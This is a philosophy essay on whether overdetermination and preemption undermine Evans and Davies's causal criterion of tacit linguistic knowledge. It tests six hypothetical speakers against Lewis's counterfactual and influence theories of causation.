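# Overdetermination and preemption as problems for causal criteria of tacit knowledge

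## The demand for one common cause, and speakers who have two mechanisms

Tacit knowledge of a language is knowledge that speakers use without being able to state it. An adult speaker of English understands sentences that are new to her, and the usual explanation is that she works out their meaning from the words and how they are combined. Yet she could tell a linguist very few of the rules she uses. Noam Chomsky brought the idea into philosophy in the 1960s with his claim that every speaker knows the grammar of her language, and in the 1980s the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies tried to define such knowledge. On their causal account, a speaker tacitly knows a rule only if one inner state helps to cause all her responses that conform to it.

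This answer runs into an old problem about events that have more causes than they need, as when two stones hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it alone. Philosophers of causation still disagree about such cases. Suppose a speaker has two separate mechanisms for one rule, each able to produce every response the rule calls for. She seems to know the rule at least as well as anyone else, but it is much less clear that any one state causes all her responses.

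"Knowledge" is a slightly awkward word here, because tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. Davies lists three differences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*. The speaker has no conscious access to tacit knowledge. It involves concepts she possesses only tacitly; for example, people who have never heard of a noun phrase use noun phrases perfectly well. And she cannot combine it with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions.

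### Quine's challenge

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine imagined two schools in Denmark. One teaches English by an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, the other by a streamlined grammar due to the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposed that the grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they pick out exactly the same infinite set of well-formed English sentences. The boys from both schools sound alike. Both grammars fit what all the boys do, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Fitting requires only a true description, so falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies. Guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and Quine reserved the word for people who know the rule and can state it.

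Native speakers of English cannot state either grammar, so on Quine's usage both grammars fit their behavior but neither guides it. Chomsky and his followers wanted an intermediate notion, on which a speaker heeds rules she cannot state, so that one of two equivalent grammars could be right for her and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could support such a claim. Her verdicts on which strings of words are sentences cannot, since both grammars predict the same ones.

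In Quine's schematic example, one grammar divides the sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and the other divides it into "A" and "BC". Quine thought it was useless to ask native speakers which division is the real one, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. He also answered the objection that any rival to the natural grammar would be too complicated for the problem to come up in practice. In that case, he argued, the linguist can choose the simplest grammar that yields the right sentences, and the further claim about what is in the speaker's mind adds nothing.

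Quine thought the middle notion could be rescued. He suggested that the difference might show in a speaker's readiness to make or accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences, and he asked for an explicit criterion. He granted that a speaker of English has an infinite repertoire and so cannot have learned its sentences one at a time, which he found too obvious to count as a claim. His doubt was about the choice between two workable sets of rules.

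The same doubt arises about meaning. Donald Davidson proposed that a theory of meaning for a language should have axioms for the words, from which theorems follow that give the conditions under which each sentence is true. Any set of theorems follows from more than one set of axioms. If a speaker gets all the theorems right, what makes it the case that she knows one set of axioms rather than another?

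### One state behind ten sentences

Evans (1981), in *Reply*, a paper on semantic theory and tacit knowledge, took up the question for a language with ten names, "a", "b" and so on, and ten predicates, "F", "G" and so on. A sentence consists of one predicate joined to one name, so there are one hundred sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry; "F" means bald and "G" means happy. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

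Three theories give the correct truth condition for each of the hundred sentences. The list theory has a hundred axioms, each giving the truth condition of one sentence. The twenty-axiom theory has an axiom for each name, such as "'a' denotes John", and one for each predicate, such as "a sentence that joins 'F' to a name is true if and only if the thing the name denotes is bald". Together, these two axioms imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. In the twenty-one-axiom theory, the axiom for "F" states only that an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald, and a separate axiom states that joining a predicate to a name yields a truth when the named object satisfies the predicate.

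This language is finite, so the point Quine granted about English does not apply to it. It is small enough for a speaker to learn all hundred sentences separately, as one learns a phrase book. A speaker who gets every sentence right fits all three theories, and the list theory is now a serious rival to the other two.

Evans's answer was that the theories differ in what they imply about the speaker's internal states. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, quotes his account at length. To know tacitly that "a" denotes John is to be disposed to judge correctly when a sentence is true, if it joins "a" to a predicate one already understands. Evans took "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, so that to ascribe one is to ascribe an underlying state that produces the regular behaviour. A speaker who tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory has twenty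 such states. Two of them produce her response to any one sentence, and each helps explain her responses to ten sentences. A single state is therefore involved in her responses to "Fa", "Ga" and the other eight sentences containing "a", whereas a speaker who knows only the list theory has a separate state for each of the hundred sentences. That single state makes it true that the first speaker knows "'a' denotes John" as a rule, even though ten unconnected facts about ten sentences would have given the same outputs.

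This keeps the causal half of Quine's idea of guidance and drops the requirement that the speaker be able to state the rule. It also puts nearly all the weight on the causal structure, because Evans denied that the state is a belief. His example, which Wright elaborates, is a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she wants and believes. The rat just avoids it. A speaker's state for "a" resembles the rat's in this respect, since it has one use, which is understanding sentences that contain "a". No further web of reasons could settle which rule she knows, so the count of states and the reach of each have to settle it. (The exact wording of the requirement, and the general condition that Davies built on it, differ in ways that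 matter later.)

### Causes that an effect could do without

A natural first test of whether one event caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* puts it as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". When this holds, the effect has but-for dependence on the cause. The test concerns actual causation, which is about what brought about a particular event on a particular occasion. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*, gives the example of an assassin whose poisoning of a coffee caused the victim's death, which is a different claim from the general one that poison kills.

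The test works well when Suzy alone throws a rock at a bottle. Without her throw the bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw caused it to shatter. If Billy also throws, just as accurately, three things can happen.

In the first case, the two rocks strike at the same instant, each with enough force to break the bottle. This is symmetric overdetermination, in which two causes operate together, each is enough for the effect, and neither has priority. In the second, Billy is about to throw but puts his rock down when he sees Suzy throw hers. This is early preemption, because Suzy's throw breaks the bottle and stops the rival process before it starts. In the third, both throw, but Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. This is late preemption, because the shattering itself prevents Billy's rock from breaking the bottle. The example of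 late preemption comes from the journal version of *Causation As Influence*, where David Lewis, the best-known defender of counterfactual theories, renames the two kinds of preemption early and late "cutting".

The shattering does not have but-for dependence on Suzy's throw in any of the three cases, because Billy would have broken the bottle without her. Yet in both kinds of preemption nearly everyone judges that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. People are less sure about the simultaneous rocks. One can call each throw a cause, or hold that only the two throws together are the cause, and both answers seem odd. Lewis (2004) conceded in the opening lines of *Causation as Influence*, a longer version of his paper, that the simplest counterfactual analysis "breaks down in cases of redundant causation", which is the general name for all such cases. He regarded early preemption as the easy kind.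 Once Billy has put his rock down, the shattering does depend on Suzy's rock being in the air, and that in turn depends on her throw, so a chain of dependence leads back to her. There is no such chain when Billy's rock is still on its way.

*Varieties of redundant causation* (2013), a book chapter on these puzzles, points out that it can be very difficult to work out which events caused an effect if we do not know the underlying causal structure. The same applies to speakers, because a correct answer about whether "Fa" is true looks the same in all three stories, just as a broken bottle does.

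### Six speakers

The rule "'a' denotes John" and its ten sentences, numbered 1 to 10 from "Fa" onwards, are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose six speakers respond correctly to all ten. The single-state speaker and the list speaker come from Evans's own contrast, and the other four are constructed to challenge his demand for one common cause. The list speaker takes in each sentence whole. The other five have one ordinary state for each predicate and differ only in how they deal with "a". M1 and M2 are two mechanisms, each of which could by itself produce every output the rule requires. Whether two such mechanisms might make up one state is a separate question, so I assume for now that they are plainly separate, say in different parts of the brain and acquired at different times.

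- The single-state speaker has one mechanism, S, which brings in John whenever she hears "a". It acts in all ten sentences, and nothing else in her could do its job.
- The simultaneous speaker has M1 and M2, and both act every time she hears "a". Either would have been enough, and neither gets there ahead of the other.
- The backup speaker also has M1 and M2, but M2 stays idle as long as M1 works. M1 has never failed, so it has produced all ten outputs.
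- The race speaker sets M1 and M2 going together, and whichever finishes first fixes the output. The winner varies from sentence to sentence: M1 wins on six of the ten, say, and M2 on four.
- The divided speaker has two narrower mechanisms, D1 and D2, which cover five sentences each. D1 can do nothing with the sentences that belong to D2, and D2 can do nothing with those that belong to D1.
- The list speaker has ten mechanisms, L1 to L10, one for each sentence. She has in effect learned ten separate facts, all of which happen to concern John.

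| Speaker | Produces outputs 1 to 5 | Produces outputs 6 to 10 | Could have produced them, but did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state | S | S | Nothing |
| Simultaneous | M1 and M2 together | M1 and M2 together | Nothing |
| Backup | M1 | M1 | M2, on all ten |
| Race | M1 on 1, 2 and 4; M2 on 3 and 5 | M1 on 7, 9 and 10; M2 on 6 and 8 | The slower mechanism, each time |
| Divided | D1 | D2 | Nothing |
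| List | L1 to L5, one each | L6 to L10, one each | Nothing |

The simultaneous speaker corresponds to the case of the two rocks that land together, the backup speaker to early preemption, and the race speaker to late preemption. The other three speakers have no redundancy, and for them the but-for test gives the verdicts Evans would want. Without S, the single-state speaker would get none of the ten sentences right, so all her outputs depend on that one state. Without D1, the divided speaker would lose five of the ten, and without L3, the list speaker would lose one.

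If the simultaneous speaker loses M1, all ten outputs are unchanged because she still has M2, and losing only M2 also changes nothing. By the same test, then, neither mechanism causes anything. One may answer that the test is too crude and that each mechanism causes every output. Then she has two states of the kind Evans asked for, making eleven states for ten names, and it becomes unclear whether he meant at least one state per name or exactly one. Wright, who defended a rival account on which speakers embody something like a program for computing meanings, saw no a priori reason why axioms and brain states should match one to one. But he was objecting to Evans's way of counting states, which leaves open what Evans himself should conclude about her.

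Intuition is firmer about the backup speaker. M1 caused every output, just as Suzy's rock caused the shattering, and M2 was never active. But every output would still have occurred without M1, so the test that exposes the divided speaker by removing one mechanism would not distinguish M1 from an idle part.

The race speaker is the hardest of the six cases. If one considers only which mechanism produced which output, she resembles the divided speaker, because some of the ten come from one source and the rest from another, so no single state produced them all. But she resembles two single-state speakers combined if one considers what each mechanism was able to do. Which comparison is right depends on whether Evans's "explanation of why the subject reacts" concerns particular responses on particular occasions or a standing capacity. Both readings have the same result for a speaker with one mechanism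 per rule, so Evans did not need to choose between them for his example.

These results are somewhat perverse. Evans wanted the ten responses to have a common source rather than ten separate ones, and the simultaneous, backup and race speakers each have two such sources. If a single-state speaker gains a second mechanism as good as her first, she can still do everything she could do before, and she would keep "a" after an injury that would previously have removed it from her language. Yet on the simplest understanding of "cause", no state of hers now causes her ten responses. If Evans's demand means what it appears to mean, she therefore no longer tacitly knows a rule that she knew before.

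## What Evans, Davies and Wright require of the inner state

Whether a speaker loses her tacit knowledge by having a second mechanism depends on exactly what Evans required of the inner state, and his wording allows more than one answer. Davies restated the requirement more generally, and Wright doubted that it could support the conclusions Evans drew from it. Nobody seems to have raised redundancy as an objection to Evans or Davies, so we have to infer from their definitions how they would treat a speaker with two mechanisms.

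### Evans's twenty states

Evans's definition of tacit knowledge of "a", which Wright quotes in symbols, uses a conditional about how the speaker would judge sentences that join "a" to predicates she knows. The definition for a predicate such as "F" is the same, with the roles of name and predicate exchanged.

If a disposition were nothing more than the truth of such a conditional, a speaker who had learned all hundred sentences one by one would satisfy the definition too, because giving the right verdict on each sentence makes all twenty conditionals true. The definition therefore needs Evans's "full-blooded" sense of "disposition", which brings in the underlying state, and his count of twenty states. Two of these states should help to explain "why the subject reacts in the way that he does" to any one sentence, and each state should do so for ten sentences.

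Twenty states with ten sentences each give two hundred pairings of state and sentence, as do a hundred sentences with two states each. The simultaneous speaker doesn't fit this count, because M1 and M2 both act whenever she hears "a". She has twenty-one states, and three of them help to produce her response to "Fa". If Evans was describing everything in the speaker that deals with names and predicates, she fails his requirement. But he wrote only that there should be twenty such states, and she does have twenty. If we leave out M2 and count M1 with the other nineteen, two of these twenty help to produce each response, and each of them serves ten sentences. She therefore meets the requirement despite having an extra state.

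The count also excludes some unwanted common causes. Hearing helps to cause all ten of any speaker's responses to sentences with "a", including the list speaker's. If any common cause were enough, everyone who can hear would count as knowing the rule. But hearing contributes to all hundred responses, and Evans wanted a state that contributes only to the ten the rule covers.

### From shared axioms to shared causes

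Davies's version starts from how a theory derives its results. The twenty-one-axiom theory uses three axioms to derive the truth condition of "Fa". By the combination axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the thing that "a" denotes satisfies "F". By the axiom for "a", "a" denotes John, and by the axiom for "F", an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. Therefore "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The derivation for "Ga" replaces only the axiom for "F", so the axiom for "a" is a common factor in these two derivations and in eight others.

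Where the derivations for ten sentences share an axiom, Davies required a causal common factor, a component of the speaker that helps to produce all ten responses. His mirror constraint generalizes this to any theory by requiring that wherever derivations share an axiom, the corresponding processes in the speaker share a cause. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, put the requirement more loosely, in terms of roles. A mechanism embodies tacit knowledge of an axiom if it mediates causally between the speaker's representations in a way that is "structurally analogous" to the way the axiom mediates between premises and conclusions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) still uses the causal part of the account, under the name causal systematicity.

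If the constraint requires only that there be a shared cause wherever derivations share an axiom, it is too easy to meet. No two derivations in the list theory share an axiom, so every speaker trivially satisfies the constraint for that theory, including one who plainly works with names and predicates. Jane Heal's restatement of Davies's account in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) avoids this problem. It requires each proposition of the theory to have its own separate element in the person, and the whole causal pattern to duplicate the logical pattern. A speaker with one state behind ten sentences then fails to match the list theory, because she has a shared cause where the theory has no shared axiom.

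The reference to roles matters most for the axiom about combination. All hundred derivations use this axiom, so a state that corresponds to it would contribute to all hundred responses. The speaker's hearing also contributes to all hundred, but it does not correspond to the axiom because it has the wrong role. It supplies the sentence to be understood, but it does not take her from a named object and a condition to the circumstances in which the sentence is true.

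The form in which a state holds its information does not matter. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart and predicts how other people's hearts will behave by experimenting on it. She argues that, on Davies's account, features such as the spare heart's size and the resilience of its muscle would amount to a tacit theory of hearts, because each affects a whole class of predictions, as an axiom would. By the same reasoning, M1 and M2 could store the link between "a" and John in quite different ways and both have the right role.

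Davies once mentioned a person who has two "copies" of the same theory, and he did not suggest that the duplication threatens her tacit knowledge. But his case is different, because she uses one copy to make her own decisions and the other to try to understand other people. Neither copy stands in for the other, and each could be a common cause within its own domain.

### How many states, and of how many outputs

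For the ten sentences with "a", the demand for a common cause could mean any of these:

- **Exactly one.** One state, and no other, is a cause of all ten responses.
- **At least one.** Some state is a cause of all ten, whether or not another state is too.
- **Some cause for each.** Each of the ten responses has some state or other as its cause.

"State" here means a state whose function is to deal with "a", which excludes hearing and the states for predicates. The verdicts also depend on the assumption that when M1 and M2 act together, each is a cause of the response, and theories of causation differ on this.

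| Speaker | Exactly one | At least one | Some cause for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Simultaneous | Fails: M1 and M2 both qualify | Passes | Passes |
| Backup | Passes: only M1 has acted | Passes | Passes |
| Race | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Divided | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| List | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The requirement that each response have some inner cause is too weak. The list speaker meets it, because L1 causes her response to the first sentence, L2 causes her response to the second, and so on. Any creature whose responses have inner causes would meet it too. Evans's case depends on distinguishing this requirement from the stronger one that a single state causes all ten responses. The first does not imply the second, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that one person is everyone's mother.

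Requiring exactly one state is too strict, because it excludes the simultaneous speaker, in whom M1 does everything that S does for the single-state speaker. It also makes her knowledge depend oddly on what M2 is doing. While M2 is idle, she is a backup speaker and knows the rule. She stops knowing it when M2 starts to act alongside M1, and knows it again if M2 then breaks down. Worse, there is no other theory to credit her with. She does not match the list theory, because each of her states serves ten sentences. Nor can we credit her with a theory that states "'a' denotes John" twice, because it would have the same content as one that states it once. So she would fit all three of Evans's theories and tacitly know none of them, although she understands "a" by rule in every sentence.

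Some of the wording does suggest exactly one state per axiom, since Heal says the causal structure has to be "isomorphic" to the theory, which in the mathematical sense pairs each axiom with one state and each state with one axiom. But she and Davies had single mechanisms in mind, and the point of the comparison was to separate shared structure from unshared structure. Requiring at least one state per axiom allows a spare, serves that purpose just as well, and gives what seem the right verdicts on five of the speakers. It is also the natural reading of Davies's formulation, on which *a* mechanism embodies an axiom if it has the right role, and which doesn't forbid a second.

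The race speaker fails along with the divided and list speakers, because M1 produces six of her ten responses and M2 the other four, so no state is a cause of all ten. But each of her mechanisms, unlike theirs, can handle every sentence that contains "a".

### Particular responses or a standing capacity

Evans's phrase "why the subject reacts in the way that he does" could refer to a particular reaction, such as the speaker's verdict on "Fa" when she heard it on Tuesday. The question is then one of actual causation, and for the race speaker the cause is whichever mechanism finished first. The phrase could also refer to the regular way she reacts to "Fa" and other sentences containing "a". We explain that regularity by citing the basis of a standing capacity, just as we explain a glass's fragility by its structure, whether or not the glass ever breaks.

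If the demand concerns particular responses, the race speaker's knowledge depends on luck. Suppose that M1 happens to win on all ten sentences on Monday, but M2 wins on four of them on Tuesday. Only Monday's responses have a common cause, though nothing about her has changed except the timing. Anyone who says that she tacitly knows the rule on Monday but not on Tuesday has to explain why a run of wins should have given her that knowledge.

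A further difficulty is that a speaker has given no responses to sentences she has never heard, so there are no responses whose causes could be examined. Yet the rule covers those sentences, and the ability to understand new sentences was the reason for attributing rules to speakers. For example, a list speaker who has heard only "Fa" has one state that causes every response she has ever given to a sentence containing "a". To exclude her, we have to ask how she would respond to other sentences, which is a question about her capacities.

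Evans's talk of dispositions fits this. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on his account, quotes a passage in which he holds that to say someone tacitly knows a theory of meaning is to ascribe "a set of dispositions" to her, one for each expression that has its own axiom. She has these dispositions even while she is asleep.

On this understanding the race speaker can pass. M1 and M2 could each sustain the whole pattern of ten responses alone, so she has at least one state that is a basis for all of it. The divided speaker still fails, since D1 could sustain only half of the pattern. The basis must be a single state. If a collection could count, L1 to L10 together would be a basis for the list speaker's regular responses, and the demand would again exclude nobody.

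The redundancy remains, however, because the race speaker's capacity now has two bases, each sufficient for it. If she lost M1, she would still have the capacity. We can therefore ask about the capacity, as we did about the broken bottle, whether either of two sufficient conditions explains it when losing just one would not remove it. The but-for test works no better for the capacity than it did for her responses.

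Requiring only that a state could sustain the pattern may also admit too much. Consider a speaker who produces all her responses from ten separate list mechanisms but has M2 in reserve. M2 could sustain the whole pattern, so she would count as tacitly knowing the rule, even though M2 has never contributed to her understanding of anything. This fits poorly with Evans's idea that the pattern flows from the state. One could require that the state be able to sustain all ten responses and actually produce some of them. The race speaker would pass, and the speaker with an unused reserve would fail. But then a single response from M2 would make the second speaker count as knowing the rule, which seems too weak a requirement.

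### Wright's objections and the replies

Wright's main objection would apply even if every speaker had just one mechanism for each rule. He accepted that patterns in how people learn and lose words might show that one state lies behind ten sentences, but he asked why this should favor a theory with axioms for names and predicates. One could account for the same data by keeping the list theory and adding a separate hypothesis about the brain, that a single neural state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains "a". If so, the common cause is a fact about her brain and gives no reason to say that she has even tacit knowledge of what "a" denotes.

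A case Davies devised in 1987 shows that the worry is real. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a speaker who has the list theory written inside her and stores the hundred results in a memory of ten rows and ten columns. Each cell needs two types of nutrient and loses its contents if the supply fails. When a supply fails, she loses the same group of sentences as someone who had forgotten an axiom for a name or a predicate, which suggests one supply for each row and one for each column. She then meets Evans's count exactly, with twenty supplies, two for each sentence and ten sentences for each supply. Yet all she has is a list, and Wright's combination of a list and a causal hypothesis describes her correctly.

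Davies's answer was that the supplies do not respond to what the cells contain, and that tacit knowledge needs a causal structure that is sensitive to the information in it. He therefore also looked at what happens when a speaker revises an axiom. The essay suggests that someone could invent a nutrient story for revision too, since Davies has not said what makes a structure informational rather than merely causal. It ends by denying that tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge at all, because it has no connection with reasons or justification. That may be too quick, but it shows how much depends on the causal condition, since we have no independent way of telling what the speaker knows that could correct the condition if it gave the wrong result about M1 and M2.

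Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, defends the mirror constraint against Wright. To the complaint that a theory built to mirror causal structure need not be about meaning, he replies, as the essay reports it, that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the standards for a satisfactory one ensure that it yields meanings. This seems right, but the list theory yields the same meanings, so the reply does not explain why an inner common cause should decide between the two theories. Explaining that requires something like Davies's sensitivity to information.

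Wright also asked why Evans, whom he took to be ascribing the twenty-one-axiom theory, described only twenty dispositions. That theory is useless without its axiom about combination, but a speaker with Evans's twenty dispositions already combines names and predicates correctly, so a twenty-first would add nothing. Wright could think of no plausible change to the definitions that would allow for one. Twenty dispositions do match the twenty-axiom theory, in which the axiom for each predicate includes an instruction for combining it with a name.

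Davies treated the choice between these two theories as a real question about the speaker, in a paper subtitled "Can a 5% Difference Matter?" The speakers who match them differ in causal structure. In a speaker who matches the twenty-one-axiom theory, one component does the combining for all hundred sentences. In a speaker who matches the twenty-axiom theory, each of ten predicate states does its own combining. The second speaker performs the same operation in ten places, but she has no redundancy, because the state for "F" cannot combine "G" with anything. She is a divided speaker with respect to combination, and all three readings of the demand treat her as one. On the two readings that are not too weak, she does not tacitly know the general axiom, although all her responses conform to it.

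Wright also objected that Evans's account was circular, because it defined knowledge of a name in terms of knowledge of predicates and vice versa. He thought that a good account of a disposition should say independently what it is a disposition to do and when it will show itself. He granted that the circle reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, and that it does no harm if the aim is only to describe the dispositions for someone who already has the concept.

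Wright's own proposal would allow redundancy. He compared speakers to homing pigeons. A theorist can work out, without experiments, a program that would take a bird home from any location, and then leave science to find out how the bird embodies it. The states that carry the program's items of information need not be the bases of separate dispositions, or match the axioms one to one. There would then be no reason to demand exactly one state for each axiom, and the simultaneous, backup and race speakers could all embody "'a' denotes John" twice.

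It is hard to say when a speaker embodies one program rather than another, and Wright admitted that the notion of embodying a program urgently needed clarification. He required that the program have a finite base, because nobody understands how to build a computer that contains infinitely many independent items of information. This rules out a list of sentences for English, but not for Evans's language, where the list theory has only a hundred axioms. Saying that a speaker of that language embodies the twenty-axiom program and not the list seems to require facts about which inner states serve which sentences. This is one reason to agree with Miller, who argues that Wright's proposal presupposes the account of Evans and Davies and so cannot replace it. Wright can allow an axiom to have several states, but he still has to say what makes M1 and M2 embodiments of the same axiom, when L1 to L10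 are embodiments of ten different ones.

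## Verdicts from counterfactual and regularity theories of causation

The verdict on the simultaneous speaker has so far rested on the assumption that when M1 and M2 act together, each causes her response. Philosophers of causation disagree about that, and their theories also imply different verdicts on the backup and race speakers. Their examples involve rocks, bullets and soldiers rather than speakers, so a verdict on a speaker has to come from a parallel example or, if there is none, from the theory's definition of causation.

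Most of the theories apply to particular events. M1 is a state, but its activity when the speaker hears "Fa" is an event, so let us say that M1 causes a response if its activity on that occasion does. We can then ask whether a single state causes all ten responses.

### Dependence and chains of dependence

On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have occurred without the first. Neither M1 nor M2 then causes the judgement about "Fa" in any of the three speakers, because each speaker would still have made it if she had lost either mechanism. This result is odd because each speaker's state for "F" still counts as a cause of the judgement, while nothing in her that deals with "a" does.

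Few philosophers accept this theory as it stands. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* mentions David Coady as an exception, and *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, argues that the debate about how to respond to preemption is premature. Most others have followed Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which treats but-for dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. On Lewis's theory, one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. To judge what would have happened without an event, Lewis considered the possible situation without it that differs least from the actual one. Normally, that situation has the same history as the actual one until just before the event.

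This works for the backup speaker if M1 blocks M2 before retrieving anything. She hears "Fa", M1 starts and thereby blocks M2, and M1 then retrieves John, so she judges that he is bald. Without the retrieval, M1 would still have started and blocked M2, and she would have made no judgement. The judgement therefore depends on the retrieval. The retrieval depends on M1's starting, since M2 would have carried out a different retrieval. Lewis rejected reasoning back from a missing effect to a missing cause, because it changes more of history than it needs to. On his view, one cannot object that without the retrieval M1 would never have started and M2 would have produced the judgement instead. The same two steps link M1 to her other nine responses, and no chain starts from M2, so M1 is the one state that causes all ten.

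The chain needs an event that occurs after M2 has been shut off and belongs only to M1's process. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, explained this requirement with diagrams of neurons. There is such an event if M2 shuts off once M1 starts. But M2 might instead monitor M1 until it has delivered John, and take over if any step fails. The judgement would then occur even if any one step in M1's process were removed, so it depends on none of them, and by the 1973 theory M1 causes nothing. Whether M1 counts as a cause therefore depends on how good the backup is, and it would be strange if a speaker's knowledge of "a" did too.

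Differences in reliability don't raise a similar problem, because M1 can cause the response even if M2 would have been more likely to get it right. Lewis imagined a switch that turns off a reliable system for producing an effect and turns on an unreliable one. If he throws the switch and the unreliable system happens to work, he has caused the effect, although he made it less likely.

Appealing to chains of dependence does not help with the race speaker. If M1 needs 300 milliseconds on some sentence and M2 needs 340, she would have responded at 340 had M1 not started. She would also have responded at 340 had M1 started but the retrieval at 200 not occurred, because M2 would still have been running. The same is true even of an event at 299, since only the response itself stops M2. A chain of dependence therefore runs from M1's starting to every later event in M1's process, but the response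 does not depend on any of those events. The simultaneous speaker's response does not depend on them either, though in that case M2 would have produced the response at the same time.

In a 1973 footnote, Lewis set aside symmetric cases like the simultaneous speaker's as "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinions about them, and he set them aside again in 2000. That is reasonable when testing a theory of causation, but it helps Evans less, because we have a fairly firm opinion that this speaker knows what "a" denotes. If nothing that deals with "a" causes her responses, either the demand for a common cause is wrong or the theory of causation is.

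### Lewis's amendments of 1986

By 1986 Lewis regarded late preemption as a serious problem. One obvious repair is to treat the response at 340 milliseconds as a different event from the response at 300, so that the actual response depends on M1. Lewis called an event fragile to the extent that it could not have occurred at another time or in another manner, and he gave two reasons against relying on fragility. First, if tiny differences make a new event, nearly everything becomes a cause. Poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner would be a cause of his death. Similarly, a street noise that delayed the speaker by a few milliseconds would be a cause of her judgement. The second reason, which matters more when both processes are in the same person, is that the losing process may also affect the timing. If M1 and M2 compete for the same limited resources, M2 slows M1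 down, and the response at exactly 300 milliseconds depends on both.

Lewis preferred a second repair, based on the idea that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. M1's process in the race speaker closely resembles the process by which S works in the single-state speaker, where the response does depend on S. In the race speaker, the response fails to depend on M1 only because M2 is also present. Lewis said that an effect quasi-depends on a cause when the process between them is of a kind that shows ordinary dependence in most other surroundings, and he was inclined to count quasi-dependence as causation. M1 then causes the six responses on which it wins, and M2 causes the other four. The loser causes nothing, because its process never reaches a response. This gives the right cause for each response, but the race speaker still has no state that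 causes all ten.

The amendment makes a difference for the simultaneous speaker. M1 and M2 each cause all ten responses, because the process from either one to the response would have shown dependence had the other been absent. Lewis accepted this consequence for symmetric cases in general but did not insist on it. He said the hardest of them could be left as "spoils to the victor", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, meaning that whichever theory does best on the clear cases may decide the unclear ones.

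Lewis, drawing on work by Martin Bunzl, also thought that the hardest cases are rare, because in realistic examples of overdetermination the two causes usually bring about some intermediate event jointly. Suppose that M1 and M2 both send signals to the state for "F", which fires more vigorously when it receives two signals than when it receives one. The vigorous firing needs both mechanisms and produces the judgement. Chains of dependence then run from M1 and from M2 to the judgement, so both are causes even on Lewis's 1973 theory. The exception would be a state with a perfectly sharp threshold, which fires in exactly the same way for one signal or two, and Lewis doubted that the actual world contains such thresholds.

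Lewis noted a weakness in this argument. Without the vigorous firing, there might have been a feeble one that led to the same judgement. He replied that when we suppose an event away, we suppose it gone altogether, without a near-copy in its place. That seems a fair account of how people use such conditionals. But his reply requires that the vigorous and feeble firings be different events, and Lewis admitted that there may be no right answer about whether they are. If there is none, then on the 1973 theory it is indeterminate whether the simultaneous speaker tacitly knows the rule.

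### Causation as influence

In *Causation As Influence* Lewis gave up quasi-dependence because of a kind of case that Jonathan Schaffer had discovered and called trumping. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who must obey the senior officer if orders conflict, advance. They advance because of the major, yet nothing need interrupt the process that starts from the sergeant. Now imagine a speaker whose M1 and M2 both run to completion and agree on every sentence, but who would follow M1 if they ever disagreed. Quasi-dependence counts both as causes, since both processes are complete. Intuitively only M1 is a cause, because of how she would handle a conflict that has never arisen.

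Lewis newly proposed looking at more than whether the effect occurs. An alteration of an event is either a slightly different version of it or a similar event in its place, and one need not decide which. C influences E if, across a good number of alterations of C that are not too far from what actually happened, the alterations of E that would have followed are not all the same. Causation is a chain of one or more steps of influence. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

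Suppose that, in the race speaker, M1 wins by a wide margin on some sentence. Had M1 been a little slower, or had it retrieved Harry, her response would have come later or been about Harry. Similar changes to M2 would have made no difference. So M1 is the cause, and the speaker fails for the same reason as before. The verdict is less clear when the race is close. If M2 is only 40 milliseconds behind, a slightly faster M2 would have won, and that seems to be a not-too-distant alteration. Lewis allowed that influence comes in degrees and that we may neglect small amounts of it, but the influence of a mechanism that narrowly loses is not so small. If we count it, then in a speaker whose mechanisms always finish close together, M1 and M2 each influence all ten responses, and she meets the demand after all.

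The simultaneous speaker is the limit of this series. Altering either mechanism alone can change her response. A faster M1 makes her respond sooner, and an M1 that retrieved Harry would conflict with M2, which would probably show in her answer. Lewis did not apply the theory to symmetric cases, but he remarked that if Billy's throw made roughly as much difference to the shattering as Suzy's, it would be a joint cause. By that standard, M1 and M2 both cause all ten responses.

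The backup speaker resembles an example that Lewis took from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist who can read Jones's brain wants him to act in a certain way. She would take control if she saw that he was going to do something else, but he does what she wants and she does nothing. No change to Jones's initial brain state would have changed what he did, so that state has no direct influence on his behaviour. Lewis therefore continued to define causation by chains of influence. Once the neuroscientist has decided to leave Jones alone, changes in his brain state would have changed his behaviour. His initial state influences that later stage, and so counts as a cause of what he does. The same reasoning applies to a backup speaker whose M2 checks M1 once and then stays inactive.

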